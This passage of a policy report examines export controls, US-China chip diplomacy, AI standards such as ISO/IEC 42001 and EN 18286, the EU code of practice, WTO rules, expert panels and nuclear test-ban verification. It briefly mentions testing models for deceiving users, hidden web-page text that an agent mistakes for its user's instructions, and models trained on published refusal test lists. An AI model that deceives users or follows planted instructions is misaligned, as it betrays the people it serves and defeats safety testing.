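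Most academic work is outside the rules. Information that anyone can obtain, such as a journal article or openly posted code, generally counts as published and needs no licence. Unpublished work is also exempt if it is fundamental research, which American rules define as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. They can let a sponsor check a draft for its own confidential data and remain exempt, but not if the sponsor has a general veto over publication.

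Export controls have no separate category for safety research. A published method for testing whether a model deceives its users is exempt, and a university project that will publish such a method usually is too. A company's confidential research is not exempt, but sharing it requires a licence only if the control list covers the information or if the recipient or intended use is restricted. Most general methods for training and testing models are not on the list, so a company's own secrecy is often a greater obstacle to sharing them than the law.

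The law is more restrictive where safety research involves weapons or hardware. Testing whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen may require unpublished details that are export-controlled, so testers could discuss the design of the test with a foreign colleague but not its answers. Engineers who develop secure chips to verify a treaty face a similar problem. Both sides would have to understand the chip's design well enough to trust it, but the technology for advanced chips is on the control list.

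European rules, like Wassenaar's lists, exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. Much safety research has a practical goal, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests, so a project could qualify for the American exemption but not the European one until it is published. China also restricts exports of knowledge, and its list has included some algorithms for personalised recommendations since 2020.

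Wassenaar's members have already amended one control that interfered with security research. In 2013 they added controls on technology for "intrusion software", which attackers use to break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered information they exchange to fix weaknesses. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A similar exemption could protect exchanges about dangerous behaviour in AI models if governments again controlled model weights or training methods. The earlier amendment took four years, even though Russia was then still willing to join a consensus.

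### Could an agreement use the controls?

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls give the United States leverage. China wants the chips, so Washington could offer access in return for inspections and limits on AI development. The forecast that rented and smuggled chips would supply nearly two-fifths of China's advanced computing power suggests that China would value the offer.

Governments have already traded restrictions of this kind. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both sides shelved these measures under a trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain that followed, in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while Chinese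 minerals kept flowing. The episode is good evidence that chip controls can win concessions, but the concession here was a supply of minerals, and China showed that it had leverage too.

Trading chips for safety commitments would require a condition that China could meet, like the safeguards that states without nuclear weapons must accept to buy reactor fuel. The November rule depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters. BIS will consider applications case by case, but no safety test or inspection entitles a Chinese company to a licence. The AI Overwatch Act could weaken US leverage further, since a president could not offer Blackwell-class chips in negotiations while the law prohibited their sale. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Shares in its largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November announcement, though that shows only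 what investors expected.

The other supposed benefit is a record of where chips are, which inspectors would need for the inventory described in the previous section. Licences, sales reports and customer checks add to this record, as does Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for identifying and locating processors. Nvidia said in late November that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use the software for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The company said the software covered more than 100,000 processors, but manufacturers have sold millions.

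Better tracking seems technically possible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements, although Nvidia's industry association had called them potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed this. Tracking under the bill would show where a chip is but would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

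Export records are least complete for smuggled chips, which matter most to an inventory. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant, but neither Nvidia nor the US government can count shipments it has not detected. Export controls give owners of smuggled chips a reason to hide them, so an accurate inventory might require an amnesty. China would also be unlikely to accept data that an American company collects for the US government as neutral evidence. Export records could help inspectors start an inventory outside China, but the count inside the country would depend on Chinese cooperation.

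### Do the controls make China distrust safety talks?

Critics of the controls argue the opposite, that restrictions Washington justifies on security grounds convince Beijing that safety talks are another means of containing China. The November rule gives this argument some support. BIS wrote that it would undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, citing cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. A Chinese official could reasonably see the rule as both a security measure and an American attempt to stay ahead.

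China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Yet two days later, on 19 November, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

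Beijing had a good excuse to break off safety talks that week if it regarded them simply as containment. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Its different choice in November is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, though not conclusive, because Xi was hosting a summit and had reasons to sound cooperative. Public statements also reveal little about how much Chinese officials would be willing to disclose in private.

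A weaker and more convincing version of the claim is that chip disputes take up attention and goodwill that safety talks need. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two governments held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting makes it easier to exchange chips for safety commitments, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips can delay safety work.

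Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely, but for a different reason. She said China had watched American officials fight among themselves after the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips and no longer knew whom to talk to. The November rule came from such a dispute. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it for the Commerce Department, which Bessent had accused of delay. Divided control weakens leverage as well as trust, because China has little reason to make concessions to officials who may be unable to deliver the chips.

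## Technical standards and how they become binding

American and Chinese engineers still write technical standards together, although US export controls nearly stopped them in 2019. That year the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, and American firms could no longer tell whether discussing a draft standard with Huawei's engineers counted as an export. Some stopped contributing to committees that included Huawei. From 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted standards work from the controls in stages, because the withdrawal of American firms was giving Huawei more influence over the standards. Experts from both countries sit on the same AI standards committees, although their governments have agreed on very little about AI.

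### The bodies that write AI standards

Many of the formal international standards on AI come from SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO set up in 2017 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical equipment. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the Standardization Administration of China and the United States' ANSI, which runs the secretariat. Each body appoints experts, many of whom work for technology companies, to write the drafts. The national bodies then vote on the drafts.

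IEEE, a New York-based association of engineers, lets individuals and companies take part without going through a national body. Its AI standards include one on how transparent an autonomous system should be to its users and to accident investigators. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose full members are governments, though companies can join for a fee. Chinese companies have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, among other things. ITU standards have the most influence in countries that have few experts of their own and adopt them as national policy.

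Europe has a separate committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021. Their 34 national members include the standards bodies of Britain and Turkey, so countries outside the EU vote on texts that may gain legal force inside it.

### From a proposal to a published standard

An ISO standard normally goes through these stages:

1. A national body or a committee proposes the project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and enough of them (usually five) promise to send experts.
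2. A working group writes a draft and revises it, often many times.
3. The committee's members comment, and its leaders look for consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, which is less than unanimity.
4. In the enquiry, all of ISO's national members have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
5. If the comments lead to technical changes, the members vote once more, over eight weeks, and ISO then publishes the standard.

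Leaving out abstentions, a draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose that 32 participating members vote, 22 for and 10 against. The draft fails because, although 69 per cent of the votes are in favour, 31 per cent are against. If 12 other national bodies also vote in favour, the share against falls to 23 per cent and the draft passes.

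No single country can block a standard under these rules, whereas one objection is enough to block a decision in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Governments can tolerate losing a vote on a standard because the standard does not bind them. They may care more about the outcome once a law refers to it.

ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, and three years is common. Committees then review the standard at least every five years. Three years is quick compared with the 14 years the nuclear target values took to become international, but AI companies release several generations of models in three years.

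### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It then adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses measures to reduce them. An annex lists 38 possible measures, called controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of problems. The organisation may omit controls if it can justify the omission. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

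Separate firms, not ISO, issue the certificates. They examine an organisation's records, interview its staff and, if satisfied, certify it for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic and several large cloud companies hold certificates.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company follows a process, not that its models are safe. Suppose two companies test whether their models will explain how to make a nerve agent. One releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests, and the other accepts 1 in 20. Both write down their threshold, appoint someone to check it and keep the results. An auditor could certify both, because the standard doesn't set the threshold or prescribe the test. The certificate may also cover only part of a company's work.

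A management system is still useful. A company without one may not know which version of a model it tested, or who was supposed to act on a bad result. But an arms control agreement could not rely on ISO/IEC 42001 the way nuclear safeguards agreements rely on measurement standards. An inspector comparing two plutonium measurements has figures for how much error to expect, but an auditor of a management system has no corresponding figure for how dangerous a model is.

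### American and Chinese work on tests

American standards work has moved towards AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing and running code. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, launched an initiative on agent standards. The problems it covers include identity and security. A bank needs to know whose agent is logging on to its website and what the owner has allowed it to do. A web page can also contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user.

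Companies are setting standards without waiting for formal committees. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Rival developers adopted it without a vote by any national standards body, and in December 2025 Anthropic passed it to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Such a specification can become almost unavoidable for anyone who wants their software to work with everyone else's, though it standardises the connection rather than the safety of what passes through it.

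NIST published draft guidance in January 2026 on automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that software scores. The draft covers how testers should define what they are measuring, run the test and report the uncertainty in the result. NIST has also experimented with "zero drafts" to shorten the slow early stage of standard-setting. It writes a first version of a standard with public comments, then offers it to a formal committee. Since March 1996, American law has generally required federal agencies to use suitable standards from consensus bodies, where they exist, instead of writing their own. A testing standard from such a body could therefore enter government contracts without a new act of Congress.

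China divides its national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. A technical document of February 2024 set out the safety checks a provider of generative AI services should make before launch, and a recommended national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. Officials use these checks when they decide whether to register a public chatbot, so providers have a strong reason to follow the document even though it is nominally voluntary.

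Many of the forbidden questions concern politics, so a model could pass this test and still be dangerous in ways that worry other governments. A precise threshold makes a rule enforceable, but states would also have to agree on which risk to test for. They may find it easier to share management standards. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, but the EU decided it needed a different text.

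### How EN 18286 gained legal force

EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, meaning one that CEN and CENELEC wrote at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then listed in the EU's Official Journal. It covers quality management systems, which Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have. High-risk AI includes software for sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness.

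Since 1985, EU product law has set broad requirements and left standards bodies to fill in the technical detail. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks for a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks whether it covers the legal requirement. Once a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume they meet the legal duty it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

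The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted, according to the Commission's revised request, which replaced the first in 2025. The draft of EN 18286 missed the original deadline of April 2025 by a wide margin. Its public enquiry was due to begin on 10 September 2025 but opened on 30 October, according to the retailer iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* notes that 17 partner organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could comment alongside the national bodies. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July.

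The published standard had no legal effect until the Commission listed it in a decision. That decision applied from 14 October 2026, according to the database Digital Policy Alert, almost three and a half years after the first request. Providers who implement the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

Europe could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it rested on a different idea of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company thinking only of its own objectives might worry mostly about lawsuits and its reputation, whereas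 the Act addresses the harm to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess effects on people, but it gives them wide discretion over how to respond.

Britain's standards body, BSI (2026), compared what Article 17 requires with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in showing that companies need a new one, but the gaps are specific enough to check:

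| Duty under Article 17 | What ISO 9001 provides | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the law | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General rules for making products | Process rules, with controls the company selects |
| Managing data | Nothing | Controls the company selects |
| Monitoring systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
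| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communicating with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

EN 18286 remains voluntary, since a provider may satisfy Article 17 in another way. That provider would have to persuade the authorities without the presumption of conformity, and could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if it failed, so most companies will probably follow the standard. A company that complies with EN 18286 has shown that it manages quality as Article 17 requires, but it must still prove that its system is accurate, robust and secure under Article 15. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the first AI Act standard with legal force governs how a company works and sets no level of safety for the model.

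### The missing standards and the delayed law

At the start of December 2026, providers still had no listed standards on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity or conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). These parts of the Act deal most directly with how a system behaves. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found structural problems, unclear boundaries between standards, and requirements at the wrong level of detail.

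In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay with what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the standards should be ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group can write faster, but people who could not attend every meeting have less chance to contribute.

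High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI inside products such as machinery. Companies complained that they would have to comply before they could know what compliance involved. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed in its Omnibus package to delay these duties. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the package as aimed at reducing burdens on business. The proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in case these took too long. Legislators dropped the link and kept fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

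The missing standards were the clearest argument for the delay but not its only cause. Many businesses and some governments wanted lighter rules anyway, and the Omnibus also changed laws unrelated to standards. Still, the episode shows that a committee with no authority over a law can affect when it starts to apply, because legislators had passed duties that depended in practice on a private process whose speed they did not control.

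The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to the day its listing took effect. At that pace, a standard would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be listed when the first duties begin, and companies would still have no time to prepare. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might publish guidance to fill gaps. The Act also lets it write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption, when standards are late or inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so.

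The absence of a standard reduces legal certainty and also prevents some providers from assessing themselves. A company that sells biometric identification systems may check its own compliance if it applies harmonised standards in full, but without them the Act requires an outside body to do the assessment.

### Why frontier models have a code of practice

None of these standards covers the main risks of frontier models. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act sets separate duties for such models. These duties have applied since August 2025, much too early for a standard to be ready, so legislators provided for a code of practice instead.

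Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, took comments from about a thousand participants, and finished it in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold. Signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must describe their methods in a framework, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

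The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. However, signatories get no presumption of conformity. Companies that did not sign must show that they meet the same duties in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

A code is also easier to revise, which suits a field where testers replace their methods every few months. A standard is supposed to record practice that most specialists accept, and for many frontier risks no such practice exists, so the code requires companies to define and justify their own levels of unacceptable risk. The thresholds for biological weapons, for example, therefore remain much as they were under the companies' voluntary frameworks, though a regulator can now ask for the reasoning behind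 them. Under the Act, harmonised standards are meant to replace the code eventually. Committees writing them now would have to either turn unsettled methods into fixed requirements or cover only process again.

### How world trade rules favour international standards

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can set their own safety rules for products, but the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits when they can ignore international standards. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on a relevant international standard unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. If a regulation has such an aim and follows an international standard, Article 2.5 requires other members to presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

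Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in a dispute over sardines. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a country, region or other qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its binding regulation on this standard, even though the standard itself was voluntary, because Peru had shown it to be effective and appropriate for informing consumers.

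Not every standard has this effect. In a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held in 2012 that an agreement among fishing nations did not produce an international standard, because other countries could join only by invitation. A safety standard that the United States and its allies wrote among themselves would probably fail for the same reason. A standard from SC 42, which any ISO member can join, would have a good chance of qualifying. Governments that want their AI rules to be hard to challenge therefore have a reason to work in committees that include China.

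If another country challenged the EU's preference for EN 18286 over ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's main defence would be the Commission's finding about the different ideas of risk. The EU could argue that a standard built around an organisation's objectives is inappropriate for protecting the public. The complaint would also be difficult because EN 18286 is voluntary, and the WTO agreement covers voluntary standards in a separate code of good practice with similar but softer obligations.

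The agreement may not apply to AI models at all, because it covers products and excludes services. Software that controls a medical scanner is part of a product, but a chatbot running on a foreign server looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has weaker rules on technical standards. Model weights that a customer downloads fit neither category well, and WTO members have argued since 1998 about how to classify digital products delivered over the internet. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade in 2021, which suggests it thought at least part of the law could fall under the agreement. No WTO panel has ruled on whether the agreement covers AI models.

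A ruling might be difficult to enforce in any case. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses a case can often prevent a final decision by appealing. Trade law gives regulators a reason to start from an international standard, but it currently puts little pressure on a large power that wants to depart from it.

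### Whether committees can measure safety

AI standards call for judgements that are less familiar to engineers than testing the strength of a bridge or the insulation of a cable. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that standards organisations seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A committee that decides how much a recruitment tool's error rates may differ between men and women is making a political choice in technical language. The European Commission (2025) accepted that including fundamental rights in product safety law might look like a new challenge for standards.

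Before listing a standard, the Commission uses its own checklist to assess whether the standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible and suitable for demonstrating compliance with the law. These criteria are sensible, but a reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. Two laboratories might both find that a model refuses 98 per cent of a published list of dangerous requests. That result would be weak evidence of how the model handles requests written to get past its refusals, and weaker still if the developer had trained the model on the list.

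Committees could limit standards to what specialists can already do well, such as recording which version of a model they tested, reporting statistical error or keeping test questions secret. SC 42 has begun a series on testing AI systems along these lines, including work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system. Such standards would allow two governments to compare test results, though they would not establish that a model is safe.

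### Who takes part and who pays

The most prominent objection in Europe is that companies write their own rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Google were promoting light standards that could seriously weaken the AI Act. According to Euronews (2025), the group found that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, and only 9 per cent represented civil society.

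The Commission replied that a survey in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Both claims could be right if the survey treated most consultants as independent. The campaigners counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, and without the consultancies the corporate share falls from a majority to 38 per cent. Neither count shows how much influence companies have, because consultants may have industry clients that they do not have to disclose.

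The Commission also says that industry has to be involved, because its engineers understand the technology and its firms will apply the standards. This is reasonable, since a committee without developers would probably write tests that nobody could carry out. An association of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC, a consumer organisation, took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a seat on the committee does not guarantee influence over a text written in dozens of meetings over several years.

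Taking part in standards committees mainly requires time, which experts usually give unpaid unless their employers support them. A large company can assign several engineers to a committee for years. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent consumers, the environment, workers and small firms, with average annual grants ranging from €366,000 for the workers' group, ETUC, to €1.65 million for the small-business group. These grants cover work on standards for everything from toys to machinery, as well as AI. A Commission evaluation found that the funding covered most of the organisations' costs, but that they still had trouble contributing to international standards and influencing the national bodies, which hold the votes. Poorer countries also have trouble taking part in ISO's work and get less help, which weakens the claim that ISO standards reflect a worldwide consensus.

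Readers may have to pay as well. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Some national bodies let registered users read drafts free on screen during consultation, but a small company that needs a full set of AI standards could spend over a thousand euros. Standards bodies reply that sales fund the secretariats that organise the work, which would otherwise need public money or larger contributions from industry.

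The EU's top court has weakened that defence. In a 2016 case about defective crushed stone under an Irish building, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in knowing the law justified releasing harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to disclose. That reasoning should now apply to EN 18286. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would make some standards free to read and cut the average time to write a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

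### The dispute over secrecy

Neither court ruling dealt with how committees reach their decisions. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations, and a code of conduct forbids experts to reveal without consent who said what in meetings or which organisation a speaker came from. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of a working group. The Commission replied that it held neither, although seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025.

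The campaigners want the Commission to publish minutes and affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and apply conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the court's ruling on access does not apply to drafts, because they are not law until it lists them, and that releasing preparatory documents would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that the proposed conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI developers. It pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is listed.

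The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied and noted in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She called a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. On 27 November 2026, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she made a non-binding request that the Commission improve transparency in the work of the organisations that write AI standards.

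The Commission's commercial argument is stronger for drafts, which the standards bodies sell, than for lists of participants, which they do not sell. Companies could also still take part if participants' affiliations were published. Whether to publish minutes is harder to decide, because experts may speak more frankly about weaknesses in their employers' products if nobody can quote them. A summary of each disputed point and the reasons for the decision, without names, would let outsiders follow the argument and preserve some of that frankness. It would also help regulators in other countries, who might otherwise have to adopt or reject a European test without knowing why the committee chose it.

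## Scientific panels, joint testing and research between rivals

Standards committees still lack trusted tests for many frontier risks. Governments can organise the missing science across borders by having experts assess existing evidence together, laboratories test the same models, and researchers develop new methods jointly. Assessment requires the least trust because experts mostly review published work, while joint research requires the most because each side may learn something the other wanted to keep secret.

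### Two assessments of the evidence

Governments now have two international groups of experts that review the evidence on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for managing them. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could not veto it.

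The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, and no country may have more than two. Guterres noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies, including the ITU, reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 candidates to the Assembly. China and the United States have two members each, and Russia has one. All members serve three years in a personal capacity. In March 2026 the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

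The consensus had broken by February, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, citing his ties to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion.

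Neither group needs governments to approve its text, which sets both apart from the IPCC, the climate panel:

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who approves the text | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain appointed the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The experts | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The members, by broad consensus | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
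| IPCC | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors | Governments approve each summary line by line | Six full assessments since 1990 |

Line-by-line approval by governments is slow and lets them soften wording they dislike, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute later. Without it, the AI experts can publish within months and say what they think, though any government can reply that it never agreed. The faster method seems better for most purposes, because a two-year-old assessment of AI is badly out of date. If a treaty rested on a few facts, such as how much computing a dangerous capability requires, negotiators would have reason to seek formal approval of those facts alone.

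The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is most useful for identifying gaps in knowledge. It concludes that studies show AI gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The laboratory trial with novices, described earlier, was too small to settle that question. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well they work. It judged AI testing methods underdeveloped and the institutions that could test independently "embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

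The panel makes no policy recommendations, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its next annual report is due before a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN* (2026).

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. It says this assessment is hard to produce because companies have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their models can do and security reasons not to reveal weaknesses. Companies also still control most technical tests. A panel that reviews the available research can show negotiators where evidence is missing, but it cannot obtain information that developers withhold or run new experiments.

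### How seismologists made a test ban checkable

When reporters asked whether such a divided panel could agree, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that scientists from rival countries had worked together even during the Cold War, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The best example of this cooperation is probably the work on detecting nuclear tests, which involved much more than reviewing evidence.

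In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They proposed a worldwide network of some 170 monitoring stations. New data soon suggested that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had assumed, and governments could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to compensate. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

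In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members, mainly seismologists, from East, West and neutral countries. They had no mandate to negotiate a ban. Their task was to work out how countries could exchange and analyse recordings of ground vibrations, and they tested their ideas in three trial networks:

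- For two months in 1984, stations in 37 countries sent one another brief summaries of the signals they had recorded, such as arrival times.
- In 1991, 34 countries exchanged full recordings as well, which four data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed.
- From January 1995, a single prototype data centre near Washington received recordings from a new network.

The experts moved to a single centre because the 1991 trial had shown that reconciling the work of several centres was cumbersome. They could not easily have learned that from reading published papers. Diplomats began negotiating a complete ban in January 1994, and the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The negotiations took less than three years partly because a prototype of the monitoring system was already running.

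Scientific cooperation could not create the political will for a nuclear test ban. Experts worked for 18 years before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty started, and the treaty is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including a very small one in 2006.

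An earlier limit shows how a disagreement over measurement can become an accusation of cheating. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon above 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from its seismic magnitude:

magnitude = site constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The site constant depends on how well the rock transmits vibrations. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. Many seismologists estimated the difference at about 0.35. If it were 0.35, an analyst who used the Nevada constant for a Soviet test would overstate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

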